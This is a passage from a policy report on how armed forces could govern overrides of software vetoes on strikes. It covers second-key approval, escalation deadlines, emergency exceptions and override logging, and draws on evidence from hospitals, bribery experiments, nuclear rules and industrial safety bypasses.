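Whoever names an override authority must also decide whether that person may act alone. Under a second-key rule, the strike stays blocked until a second authorised person also agrees to the override. Arkin's design has such a rule, nuclear forces require two people around their weapons, and many hospitals require two nurses to check risky drugs. The evidence for the rule from these settings is weaker than its popularity suggests, mostly because the second person often does less than expected.

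### A judgement or a witness

The second person may judge the case for the override. In the clinic case, a second officer might find too little evidence that the clinic has closed and refuse. The second person may also serve as a witness, so that nobody can release a blocked strike in secret or in anger. Someone who judges the case has to meet stricter conditions than someone who only witnesses the override.

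Pfeiffer (2020), writing about hospital medicines, defines a check as a comparison of information from two different sources. The second officer should therefore have a source the first did not use, such as fresh imagery or a contact who knows which clinics are open.

The second person also shouldn't know what the commander chose. This is hard to arrange, because a request for an override reveals that somebody wants one. The software could send every veto of a given kind to both people at once, before anyone asks to lift it, and hide each answer until both have replied. The second person would then have to examine some vetoes that the commander would have accepted anyway.

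Finally, the judge's career must not depend on the person who wants the strike. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies. In an armed force, that senior colleague may write the junior's next appraisal. So an officer from another unit is a better choice than the commander's deputy.

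A witness can have the same information as the first person and know what that person chose, but has to understand what the override does and be free to report it outside the unit. If a force wants only a witness, immediately notifying a superior may serve the same purpose without delaying the strike, but it won't prevent a lone officer from releasing the weapon at once.

### How two approvals change both errors

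The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the effect of extra approvals in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if two evaluators both approve it, with a "polyarchy", in which approval from either is enough. If each evaluator independently approves a project with probability *p*, the project's chances are:

both must approve: p²

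either may approve: 1 − (1 − p)²

Unless approval is certain or impossible, p² is smaller than p, so the hierarchy rejects more projects, both good and bad, than a single evaluator would. The polyarchy accepts more of both. A later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), also weighs the cost of the extra evaluations and works out the best number of evaluators under different conditions.

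For overrides, the "project" is lifting a veto. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the software issues 200 vetoes, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong. If a single authority lifts 10 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, there are 12 wrongful overrides and 64 justified ones.

A second person who judges equally well and independently would agree to 10 per cent of the 12 wrongful overrides and 80 per cent of the 64 justified ones, leaving 1.2 wrongful and 51.2 justified overrides. A busier second person might agree automatically half the time and judge properly the other half, approving 55 per cent of the wrongful overrides and 90 per cent of the justified ones. That would leave 6.6 and 57.6.

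| Rule | Wrongful overrides | Justified overrides |
|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 12 | 64 |
| Two independent people must agree | 1.2 | 51.2 |
| Two must agree, but the second does so automatically half the time | 6.6 | 57.6 |
| Either of two independent people may lift the veto | 22.8 | 76.8 |

If a commander whose request is refused can ask somebody else, wrongful overrides nearly double, as the last row shows. A second-key rule therefore has to forbid repeating the request to a new person unless there is new evidence.

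The independent key prevents 10.8 wrongful overrides and loses 12.8 justified strikes, so about 1.19 justified strikes are lost for each wrongful override prevented. The half-automatic key has the same ratio because both figures are half as large, at 5.4 and 6.4, but people wait just as long for it.

Waiting for the second person can also make justified strikes fail. Suppose three more fail in either case because the target leaves before that person answers. For each wrongful override prevented, 1.46 justified strikes are then lost with the independent key and 1.74 with the half-automatic one. If the second person always agreed, no wrongful overrides would be prevented, but the three strikes would still be lost to the delay.

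Whether the second key is worth having depends on how much worse a wrongful override is than a lost strike. If the two are equally bad, even the independent key does slightly more harm than good, before counting any delay. If a wrongful override is five times as bad, the independent key prevents harm equivalent to 54 lost strikes, far more than the 12.8 strikes lost by requiring it and the three more lost to waiting.

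The veto's accuracy also matters. If only 40 of the 200 vetoes are right, requiring two independent keys prevents 3.6 wrongful overrides but blocks 25.6 justified strikes, or about seven justified strikes for each wrongful override prevented. A force whose veto is usually wrong would do better to fix the software than to add a second approver.

This assumes that the first person judges as carefully with a partner as without one. If the first person instead relaxes and lifts 20 per cent of the correct vetoes, and the second is half-automatic, the pair would make 13.2 wrongful overrides, compared with 12 for one careful person alone. The pair would also make fewer justified overrides than that person.

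### Two nurses checking one dose

The best evidence on real second checks comes from hospitals, and it isn't very encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined harm to patients.

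*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports a field study in an Australian children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1 per cent) got an independent check, while 92.5 per cent got a "primed" one, in which one nurse told the other something that could sway the answer.

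The required checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, well within the range of chance. When nurses could choose, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when they did. Perhaps they asked when they had a real doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for. Nobody assigned these checks at random, so the nurses who asked for more of them may also have been more careful.

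The hospital arguably never tried truly independent checking, but a randomised trial has now tested it. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), 82 nurses worked through two-hour simulations containing planted errors. They caught 66.3 per cent of the errors when checking alone and 77.7 per cent when two checked separately.

If two people who each catch 66.3 per cent of errors worked independently, together they would catch about 88.6 per cent. If the second simply agreed with the first half the time, they would catch about 77.5 per cent, almost exactly what the trial found. This suggests that, even where the rules enforce separate checks, it is better to plan for a second key-holder who agrees automatically half the time than for a fully independent one. The match doesn't prove that anyone in the trial agreed automatically, because some errors may be hard for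 every nurse to spot.

The benefit of a second checker depended heavily on experience. Among nurses with at least five years in the job, error detection rose from 63.2 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent with an independent partner. Among less experienced nurses, it fell from 73.0 to 67.0 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. The researchers partly blamed "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. The less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors alone than as the first of two checkers. In the example above, a smaller lapse was enough to make two keys worse than one.

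The value of a second check also depends on the kind of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) describes a simulation with two planted errors. According to *Independent double checks*, guidance from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, nurses checking alone noticed a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time, and pairs always did. For a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight, detection rose only from 9 to 33 per cent. By analogy, a second keyholder will probably be good at noticing that the coordinates belong to a different building, but much worse at noticing that the damage estimate rests on a bad assumption.

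Urgency seems to make double checks less reliable. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses reached the double check, but all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step and approved it.

These results apply partly to strikes. Loafing and deference are general habits, and officers who work together every day will be prone to both. But a nurse checks doses many times a shift against prescriptions that are usually right, while an officer asked to override a veto should see far fewer cases and starts with a specific objection on the screen. The officer's check is therefore more like the ones nurses chose to make than the ones the hospital required.

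### When two officials can talk each other round

A second key should guard against honest mistakes, like those of nurses who get a dose wrong, but it should also restrain people who want the wrong outcome. The nearest evidence on restraining such people comes from experiments on bribery. Governments and anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two officials to decide together.

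Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the principle on 192 participants in Munich. One player could send money to an official, who could keep it and then grant a favour that cost the public more than the two players gained. With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals succeeded. With two officials, 47 per cent succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it, even though either official could block the deal.

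The officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and they chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange text messages for a minute, and the honest choice prevailed if they didn't then agree. The officials disagreed at first in roughly a third of the deals. In those deals, the official who chose honestly could block the corrupt choice by holding out, but 73 per cent still ended corruptly when each official got the full bribe, and 53 per cent when they shared it.

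If the first refusal had been final, only 24 and 22 per cent of the deals would have succeeded, about the same as with one official. People might have chosen differently if they had known there would be no second round, but the figures strongly suggest that the discussion caused the damage. Most arguments in the messages were about how to earn more, and few mentioned harm to others.

The result may not hold everywhere. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) added a second person to the side offering the bribe. It found no effect when people played once, but smaller bribes when they played repeatedly.

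Schikora's bribery game differs from a strike decision, because officers don't earn a bonus for a strike and the game has no real victims. But two officers in the same headquarters share a mission and have to keep working together, as Schikora's pairs did for ten rounds. The first refusal should therefore be final for that request. If the commander later finds new evidence about the clinic, they can submit a new request with the earlier refusal attached. An informal call asking the second officer to reconsider should count as a breach of the procedure.

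### What the nuclear two-person rule guards against

People often cite nuclear weapons as proof that two keys work. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, crews in American missile silos must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the purpose as preventing "a lone individual" from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts.

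Under the two-person rule, both people must be competent as well as present. An older Department of Defense manual requires each of them to understand the safety and security requirements and to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand. However, the US Air Force does not treat a brief lapse in observation as a violation if nobody had the chance to do anything wrong.

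The two-person rule guards against sabotage, theft, madness and slips by one person, but it isn't meant to catch a bad decision by someone entitled to make it. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) requires measures against any deliberate launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". A crew that receives an order checks that it is genuine and, if it is, both people turn their keys without judging whether the target is a wise one.

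The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so there is no second key for that order. Senior officers can advise, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they must then transmit and carry out the order.

A wrongful override will usually come from an authorised commander who is mistaken or too eager, a case that the two-person rule for nuclear weapons does not cover. That rule's record gives reason to trust that a second keyholder's presence guards against a rogue individual, but hardly any evidence that a second officer would correct a commander's judgement.

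Two features are still worth copying. The second keyholder should have to qualify for the role by showing that they can recognise an improper override. The keys should also be physically separate, which for software means two people at two terminals with their own credentials, because an officer who knows the deputy's password could use both keys alone.

### The "second pair of eyes" proposal

In 2026 The Cove proposed a "second pair of eyes rule", under which a second authority would have to approve any AI-recommended strike above a threshold. Each unit's procedure would specify the threshold, the rank and role of the second authority, the maximum delay the check may cause, and the record it must leave. The article suggests basing the threshold on the category of the collateral damage estimate, the probability of civilian harm, or whether a partner supplied the recommendation, but it leaves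 all the values to the units.

The proposal's four blanks are meant for approvals, but they also suit overrides, and filling them in involves some hard choices. A threshold based on the damage estimate would not have required a second key for the Hawija strike, so it is safer to base the threshold on the type of veto. Overriding any block that cites the no-strike list would then need a second key, whatever the damage estimate.

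A second keyholder who is senior to the first can refuse an override more easily, but an officer of equal rank in another headquarters may be more independent.

The maximum delay limits how much the second officer can check. The commander in The Cove's scenario has ninety seconds in all, whereas the independent check in the 2026 nursing trial added about five minutes to each set of medicines. A second officer can confirm in thirty seconds that two coordinates match, but reassessing whether a clinic is open will take longer. A unit that sets a thirty-second limit is therefore in effect asking the second officer to witness the override rather than reassess the strike independently.

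As an illustration, a unit might complete the rule this way for a planned strike on a listed site:

- **Threshold:** any veto citing the no-strike list.
- **Second authority:** a qualified targeting officer in another headquarters, with access to the list's source files.
- **Maximum delay:** thirty minutes.
- **Record:** each person's answer and reasons, entered before either saw the other's.

### The case against a second key

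The most obvious objection to a second key is delay, which in hospitals includes more than the time spent on the check itself. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, which calls for an end to mandatory double-checking, Westbrook (2026) points out that nurses also lose time looking for a colleague, who then has to interrupt other work. Second checks took about 300 nursing hours a day in one children's hospital. When an American pediatric intensive care unit dropped the requirement, errors and deaths did not rise over 40 months.

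For hurried strikes this objection is often decisive. It matters less for a planned attack on a building, which will still be there in half an hour. A force can also keep second keyholders on duty, as it does other essential staff, and this is practical if only a few kinds of veto require them. If nobody is free to turn the second key, people will find ways around the requirement. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a second nurse, interruptions and time pressure among the main reasons nurses skip double-checks.

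Another objection is that two people feel less responsible than one. The commander assumes the second officer will catch any mistake, and the second officer assumes the commander has already checked. The loafing in the nursing trial suggests this worry is well founded. A force can reduce the effect by making each keyholder answer a factual question in writing and by holding each fully responsible for the override. Splitting the work so that one person checks the building and the other checks proportionality would not help, because only one person would then have judged each question.

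The remaining objection is that a second key can create a false sense of safety. Planners may prepare a strike less carefully because two people will review any veto, and senior officers may point to two signatures as proof of care. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. The original researchers doubted that this difference was clinically important. A force that adopted a second key because of such a result could easily expect too much from it.

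The best reply is to measure how often second keyholders catch bad requests. The nursing trial planted errors and counted how many of them participants caught. A force can do the same in exercises by sending second keyholders override requests they should refuse, mixed with some they should grant, since someone who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If a second keyholder approves most of the bad requests, the key adds little but delay, and the force should retrain the person, supply better information or drop the requirement.

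Westbrook would let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. Letting an override authority ask for a second opinion at any time is sensible and adds little burden, but it can't replace a compulsory second key for the gravest vetoes. A nurse doesn't want to give the wrong drug, whereas a commander may badly want the strike, and the commanders who most need a second opinion may not ask for one because they feel no doubt.

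### Where a second key is worth having

A second key is worth requiring when the veto is usually right, a wrongful override would be much worse than a missed strike, the strike can be delayed without losing the target, and somebody with different information is available. If nobody has different information, it is better to use the time to get fresh evidence than a second signature.

The person who asks for the override should not count as a keyholder. If the commander asks to lift every veto and a superior then decides, the example has 12 wrongful overrides instead of 1.2, the same as if the superior acted alone. Two keys should therefore mean two people besides the requester. This is stricter than Arkin's requirement, which an operator who wants to fire and an immediate superior can meet together.

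| Case | Second key? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target is on the no-strike list | Yes, from outside the requesting unit | The veto is probably right, many civilians may be at risk, and a planned strike can wait. |
| The software has refused many targets in one plan | Yes, from someone who did not work on the plan | The planners may share one mistake, and one override could release dozens of strikes. |
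| Staff want to delete a prohibition or clear a protected site in advance | Yes | The change can affect many later strikes, and there is seldom any hurry. |
| The estimate exceeds the commander's limit | Only at the highest echelons | A more senior commander already decides. Another key is worth the wait when the expected harm is very large. |
| The harm may be excessive, but is within the commander's limit | No | The second person would know less about the military advantage. New facts should go to the superior instead. |
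| The data are old or suspect | No, but someone else must check the new evidence | The dispute is about a fact, and a second opinion on the same old data would not settle it. |
| The force is defending itself against incoming fire | No | The delay could kill the people the weapon is protecting. |
| Someone wants to stop a strike | Never | One person who sees a reason to stop must be able to act at once. |

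## Setting time limits, escalation steps and emergency exceptions

Senior officers and second keyholders take time to answer, and sometimes the target or the enemy won't wait. A rule on overrides must therefore state how long each person has to answer, who takes over if they don't, and what happens when the time runs out. It also needs an emergency exception, because troops under fire can't wait half an hour for a headquarters to respond. This exception is the part most likely to go wrong, since people in a hurry will be tempted to use it to get around a slow procedure.

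### From the veto to an answer

Take the earlier case in which a market opens and the forecast of civilian casualties rises from 2 to 11. The commander may approve strikes with up to 10, so the software blocks this one, some hours before the attack. The escalation path might run as follows, with illustrative deadlines:

1. The software displays the reason for the block, the age of its data, the offices that may lift the veto and the time left. The commander confirms having seen it, so that nobody later has to guess whether the message arrived.
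2. The commander has five minutes to drop the strike, change it or request an override. Moving the attack to after the market closes may bring the forecast back down, and then nobody has to override anything.
3. A request goes to the commander's superior, who has ten minutes to lift the veto, refuse or pass the case up. A superior who passes it up writes down what they could not resolve.
4. If the superior doesn't answer, the system sends the case to the higher headquarters, which has fifteen minutes. The superior may still answer during that time.
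5. The first yes or no settles the request. A refusal is final unless the commander finds new evidence.
6. If nobody has answered after thirty minutes, a default applies.

A case moves up automatically only when an office doesn't respond, and it should skip any office that can't lift the veto. Under the earlier matrix, a superior can't lift a veto that cites the no-strike list, so sending the case to the superior first would waste ten minutes.

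### What ninety seconds allows

The ninety-second window in The Cove opens at 02:47, when a partner's system recommends a target. If a machine veto appears at the start of that window, the rule might require an answer from the commander's immediate superior, a higher headquarters, or both.

Assume that response times follow an exponential distribution, a simple model of waiting in which many answers come quickly and a few take very long. The chance of an answer within *t* seconds is then

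1 − e^(−t/m)

where *m* is the average response time. Let *m* be 60 seconds for the superior and 240 for the headquarters. Both averages are invented. The superior answers within ninety seconds 78 per cent of the time and the headquarters 31 per cent.

If both must answer, and the system asks them at once, the chance is 0.78 × 0.31, or about 24 per cent, provided that neither one's speed affects the other's. If the headquarters sees the request only after the superior has answered, the two waits add up and the chance is

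1 − (240e^(−90/240) − 60e^(−90/60)) / 180 ≈ 0.16

The last column of the table shows what happens if the commander, as in the scenario, spends thirty seconds on legal advice before sending the request.

| Who must answer | 90 seconds left | 60 seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate superior | 78% | 63% |
| Higher headquarters | 31% | 22% |
| Both, asked at once | 24% | 14% |
| Both, asked in turn | 16% | 8% |

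An office that answers may still refuse to lift the veto. If each office would lift 80 per cent of wrong vetoes, as in the earlier example, they lift only about one wrong veto in six before the window closes, even when both receive the request at once.

So a rule that requires a distant echelon to approve an override within a short window is in practice a hard veto, even if the text allows overrides. That may be acceptable, for instance when the veto is based on a list that is nearly always right. But the designer should choose it openly and call it a hard veto, so that commanders plan around it instead of using their ninety seconds to seek approval by radio.

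Speeding up the headquarters would be of limited help, because it would have to reply in about 87 seconds on average, instead of 240, just to give the two offices an even chance of both answering in time. At the original speeds, a 90 per cent chance requires a window of more than nine minutes.

Escalation should add a second person without removing the first. Suppose, in the model, that either office may lift the veto, the superior has the first minute, and the case then passes to the headquarters for the last thirty seconds. If the superior can no longer answer after the first minute, the chance that anyone answers is 68 per cent, lower than if the superior had kept the case throughout. If the superior can still answer, the chance is 80 per cent.

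Real response times won't follow this curve exactly. The curve includes some almost instant answers, but people need time to read, and a busy night may slow both offices at the same time. A force can replace the invented averages by timing its own offices in exercises, preferably late at night.

### Sorting cases in advance

According to The Cove, the commander in the scenario had ninety seconds, even though a partner's analysts had already spent sixteen hours studying the pattern of life at the target. The target was one of seven on a list that a headquarters had worked on since the previous shift.

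The veto software could have checked all seven targets as soon as they joined the list. If it flagged a clinic beside one of them, the headquarters could have reviewed the flag hours before the strike and recorded a conditional clearance. The record would state that the clinic was confirmed closed at 22:00, and that the clearance was valid until 06:00 but void if anyone went in. The software would then block the strike inside the window only if something had changed. A hard veto is easier to defend in that case, because nobody has yet assessed the change.

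As with MinAI, each advance clearance should be narrow, covering one target and one objection.

The Cove also suggests that Australia publish a matrix of procedures, arranged by the phase of targeting, the tempo (deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive) and what the AI does. These categories make 45 cells, which the article leaves blank. Each cell could set a deadline and a default for overrides, so that a commander would know before a shift which vetoes no one could override in time.

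### If nobody answers

When the last deadline passes in silence, either the block stands or the strike goes ahead.

The argument for letting the block stand is that nobody with the authority to lift it has reviewed the objection. The officer may be asleep or may never have received the message. If the software is right, releasing the strike would kill the people the veto was protecting.

Releasing a blocked strike when no answer arrives would also reward delay. In the example above, 69 per cent of the blocked strikes referred to the headquarters would go ahead because it hadn't answered within ninety seconds. A commander could raise that share by sending requests when the headquarters was busiest. A senior officer who didn't want to sign for a doubtful strike could let it go ahead by not answering.

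The argument against keeping a veto in place when headquarters doesn't answer is that soldiers may die. A platoon might be under mortar fire from a building that the software's map shows as a school, while the officer who could lift the veto is away from the desk. An enemy who learned of the rule could also jam the radio link so that no veto could be lifted.

This is a strong argument for letting somebody close to the fighting decide, but a weak one for letting the veto lapse when nobody replies. If the platoon's commander lifts the veto under an emergency exception, a named person has considered the objection and answers for the result, which isn't true of a release by default. So the veto should stay in force whenever a required reply is missing, even if one of two keyholders has agreed. A separate exception should cover troops under attack.

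That still means some lawful targets escape while everyone waits. The force can recover a few of them by keeping a drone overhead and asking again, since a request that gets no answer, unlike one that is refused, can stay open.

### What American rules require when a link fails

The current edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has no separate clause on lost communications. The 2012 edition had a clause under which, if an unmanned platform lost contact, its semi-autonomous weapons could not select and engage targets that a human operator had not already selected. That clause would not have settled whether a vetoed strike should go ahead, because in that case a human has already selected the target.

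The 2023 text addresses the problem indirectly. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure", and it requires weapons robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of failures low. The clause already described comes closest to an instruction. It requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's limits to end it or obtain more operator input. When the link is down, no input can arrive, so the weapon has to end the engagement. That favours letting a veto stand, at least where it concerns one of those limits.

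The Department of Defense's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems is more direct. It requires a vehicle that unexpectedly loses its command link to move to a "pre-determined and expected state and mode", but leaves the choice of that state to the designer. The weapon may still be able to fire in that state. The guide's definition of a safe state depends on the situation, and it counts armed weapons as safe while the system is engaging a target. The guide also compares its precepts with more than 115 policy documents and similar texts, and reports that department-wide policy did not address this one. The department has since updated the guide, according to *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, so a rule-writer should check the newer wording.

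A rule on overrides should fill this gap by stating that the block stands if the link fails before the weapon has confirmed receiving an override. If the link comes back, somebody should have to send the override again.

### What should count as an emergency

An emergency exception should apply only when people are under attack or about to be attacked, and it should allow a strike only on the attackers. The people at risk will usually be the force's own troops, but they could also be civilians it is protecting.

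A valuable target that is about to escape should not qualify for the emergency exception. The 02:47 target in The Cove is urgent, but nothing in the scenario indicates that it is attacking anyone. Defending equipment alone shouldn't qualify either. The Department of Defense's directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, but only if they fire on materiel. Losing an uncrewed vehicle kills nobody, so an exception that lifts vetoes on strikes against people should be narrower.

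"Self-defence" is too loose a term to serve as the test for an emergency, as its misuse in the campaign against Islamic State showed. Whoever declares the emergency should have to state who is under fire, from where, and who can see it, which takes one sentence on the radio.

The directive's waiver for "urgent military need" is a poor model in that the directive neither defines the need nor sets an expiry date. But none of the four officials who may request the waiver can approve it, and a strike rule can separate the two roles in the same way. The commander of the troops under attack declares the emergency, and the engagement authority lifts the veto. This can happen much faster than the directive's waiver, since both may already be on the radio arranging the strike. If they lose contact, the aircrew should be able to act on the ground commander's declaration alone.

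The declaration changes who may decide and how fast, but not the law. Harm to civilians must still be proportionate, and no emergency makes it lawful to kill someone who has surrendered. Vetoes based on a protected emblem are a harder case. The earlier suggestion that nobody may lift such a veto during an attack was meant for strikes that can wait. If troops are taking fire from a building marked with a red cross, their commander should be able to lift the veto based on having seen the fire. The law normally requires a warning first, if there is time for one.

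The exception should end when the attack ends or after a short fixed period, perhaps ten minutes, whichever comes first. A new declaration can renew it. Someone outside the unit should review every use.

### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals have the longest public record of using emergency exceptions. Their computers normally show a patient's file only to the staff treating that patient, but an unconscious patient may arrive in a department that has no access. Røstad's *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis. In this procedure, usually called "break the glass", the user states a reason, the file opens, and the system logs the event.

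*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too big, and the stated reasons too uninformative, to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* reports that, in a Norwegian study of access control, staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45 per cent of users did so.

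Eight years later the problems had not gone away. Norway's auditor general tested the systems of four large hospital trusts in 2014 and published the results in Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. The trusts had two kinds of exception. One opened the files of patients who had not yet arrived, had left, or were in another department. The other, for emergencies, also reached across the division between physical and psychiatric care. The auditors found that:

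- Staff knew little about the different kinds of access or when to use them.
- The systems offered ready-made reasons that fitted the work badly, and they accepted any word or single character instead.
- The first kind of exception lasted one hour in Oslo and 24 hours at the University Hospital of North Norway. In the northern hospital, one person's use of it opened the file to other staff as well for the whole 24 hours.
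- At that hospital, secretaries and care assistants could use emergency access, which trusts usually reserved for doctors.

The Bergen trust at least reviewed its emergency access log every month, which was feasible because it kept emergencies separate from ordinary exceptions. Oslo's staff looked up records more than 100 million times a year, and all four trusts conceded that their log checks were unsuited to catching snoopers.

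The most relevant finding for strikes is the leak in the northern hospital, where an exception meant for one person and one purpose became general because the software could not keep it narrow. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a technical standard, lists four scopes for emergency access: a single entry, a single patient, several patients during one login, or a whole site with access for every user. For a machine veto, the equivalents would be one objection to one target, every objection to one target, several targets in one engagement, and a general suspension of the software. One objection to one target is the right scope for nearly every emergency. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for health records, similarly releases only the records relevant to the emergency.

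Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a record service in which emergency access ends when the user logs out, a registered patient receives an email, and a privacy officer gets a report of every use. A force can apply the same expiry and reporting to emergency overrides of a strike veto.

Hospital practice has limited value as a precedent because the stakes differ. Hospitals have good reason to make the exception easy, since a patient may die if a doctor can't open a file, whereas opening it wrongly violates someone's privacy. With a vetoed strike, people may die whether the veto is overridden or upheld. The hospital evidence is most useful as a warning about how an easy exception spreads.

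### Permits for bypassing industrial safety systems

Chemical plants and oil platforms have automatic systems that shut down equipment when, for example, the pressure in a tank rises too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass one, usually to test or repair a sensor while the plant keeps running. They need a permit, which typically states the device, the reason, the person who authorised the bypass, the expiry time and the substitute protection, such as an operator watching a second gauge. Control room staff keep a register of every bypass in force, and the next shift reads it before taking over. The international standard for such systems, IEC 61511, requires plants to set a maximum time for a bypass and to provide other protection while it lasts.

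The Piper Alpha oil platform had such a system, but it worked badly. Fire destroyed the North Sea platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Its fire pumps could start automatically, but staff had switched them to manual because divers were in the water and could have been sucked into an intake. An earlier audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, but staff continued to switch them to manual whenever divers were in the water. After the first explosion, nobody managed to start the pumps.

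The register also failed. Day-shift workers had removed a safety valve from the pipework of another pump. The night shift knew about the maintenance on that pump but not about the missing valve, and started it. The public inquiry concluded that fuel leaking from the gap probably caused the first explosion.

A bypass permit suits a veto that people already know is faulty. It is a poor fit for troops under fire, because someone has to write it beforehand. Suppose the software's list of clinics is badly out of date for one district and blocks strike after strike. Crews without a permit will be tempted to declare emergencies. A permit would let a headquarters switch off that single check in that district for twelve hours while an analyst compares each target with a current list by hand. This should need a second key, like any change that affects many strikes. Every commander coming on shift should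 see the bypass on the screen, and the check should switch back on automatically when the permit expires.

### Battle short

Warships carry equipment with cut-outs that shut it down before it overheats or injures someone. Because losing a radar or a pump in battle could lead to the loss of the ship, some equipment has a "battle short", a switch that bypasses chosen cut-outs and keeps the equipment running. The captain normally decides when to use it, and a lamp or similar signal shows that the protection is off. NASA borrowed the idea for the Apollo 11 landing in 1969, when it battle-shorted the power supply of its mission control building because it preferred damaged equipment to a blackout.

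A strike rule could use some features of this design. Engineers decide in peacetime which cut-outs the switch will bypass, so nobody has to work that out under fire. Someone has to turn the switch on deliberately, and everyone nearby can see that it is on. There seem to be no published figures on how often captains have used it, how long they left it on or how many accidents followed, so the case for copying it rests on the design alone.

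Battle short also puts the captain's own ship and crew at risk, which gives the captain a strong reason to switch the protection back on after the battle. A commander whose emergency override endangers strangers lacks that reason and may find it convenient to leave the veto off.

### What keeps an exception rare

The most important safeguard is an ordinary procedure that works. If that procedure produces both answers on time in only 24 per cent of urgent cases, and declaring an emergency takes ten seconds, people will declare emergencies. Røstad's thesis concluded that access rules should follow the way medical care actually happens. For strikes, this means settling foreseeable objections before the strike window opens.

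Removing pointless blocks helps too. Some American hospitals make clinicians go through a "break-the-glass" step to open the file of any patient who also works there. The AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises requiring this step only for the files of employees who ask for it. Otherwise clinicians will learn to click through it, as they do with drug alerts.

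Norwegian guidance for the health sector, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, requires hospitals to document the justification for emergency access and to follow up each use as a nonconformity, meaning a departure from normal procedure. A force could adopt this without treating the commander as a suspect. Reviewers would ask why the ordinary path was too slow, and whoever owns the rule would have to fix the problem or explain why it can't be fixed. Punishing every mistaken emergency declaration would be dangerous, because the next commander might hesitate while troops were dying.

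A simple cap on the number of emergencies would also be a mistake, since troops in heavy fighting may come under attack every day. It is better to compare the declarations with separate reports of attacks on the force. If a unit declared forty emergencies in a month when its troops came under fire twelve times, some attacks may have needed several strikes, but someone should find out what the other declarations were for.

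## Logging and reviewing overrides

Someone reviewing an override, whether emergency or ordinary, needs to know what the software blocked, what data it used, and what the commander knew. No armed force seems to have published a log of machine vetoes, so the advice here on what to record rests mainly on reasoning. The evidence on review is better, because armed forces have long investigated strikes that may have killed civilians, though often badly.

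### What the record should hold

In the clinic case, a full record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The order | A colonel approved a strike on a command post at 14:02, expecting two civilian casualties | It fixes what harm the commander had already accepted. |
| The veto and its stated reason | 14:05: a clinic on the no-strike list is inside the blast radius | The override may have answered a different objection. |
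| Data and software version | List of 3 March, map of 9 January, version 6.2 | An old list and a faulty program need different repairs, and other strikes may share the fault. |
| Who lifted it | The requester and both keyholders, by name and post | The reviewer knows whom to ask, and can spot anyone who approved their own request. |
| What they saw | A copy of each person's screen | It is only fair to judge people on the information they had. |
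| Their reason, in their own words | "Drone video since 11:00: windows boarded, nobody in or out" | The reviewer can watch the same video. |
| The times | Request 14:09, answers 14:24 and 14:31, release 14:40 | Fifteen minutes is enough for a real check, and four seconds isn't. |
| The outcome | Command post destroyed, clinic damaged, casualties not yet known | Nobody can learn from an override without finding out what it did. |

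The software can fill in most of the override log automatically, which matters because people in a hurry leave blanks. It should copy the visible part of the screen. Citigroup's trader could see only 18 of 711 warnings without scrolling, so a log listing all 711 would give reviewers the false impression that the trader had read them.

Whoever overrides a veto should give the reason before the weapon is released, because it is easy to misremember it as a better one afterwards. Under fire, a recording of the radio call is enough. The Cove suggests a spoken routine for AI recommendations in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model's identifier and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each. For a veto, the operator could read out the objection and the age of the data in the same way.

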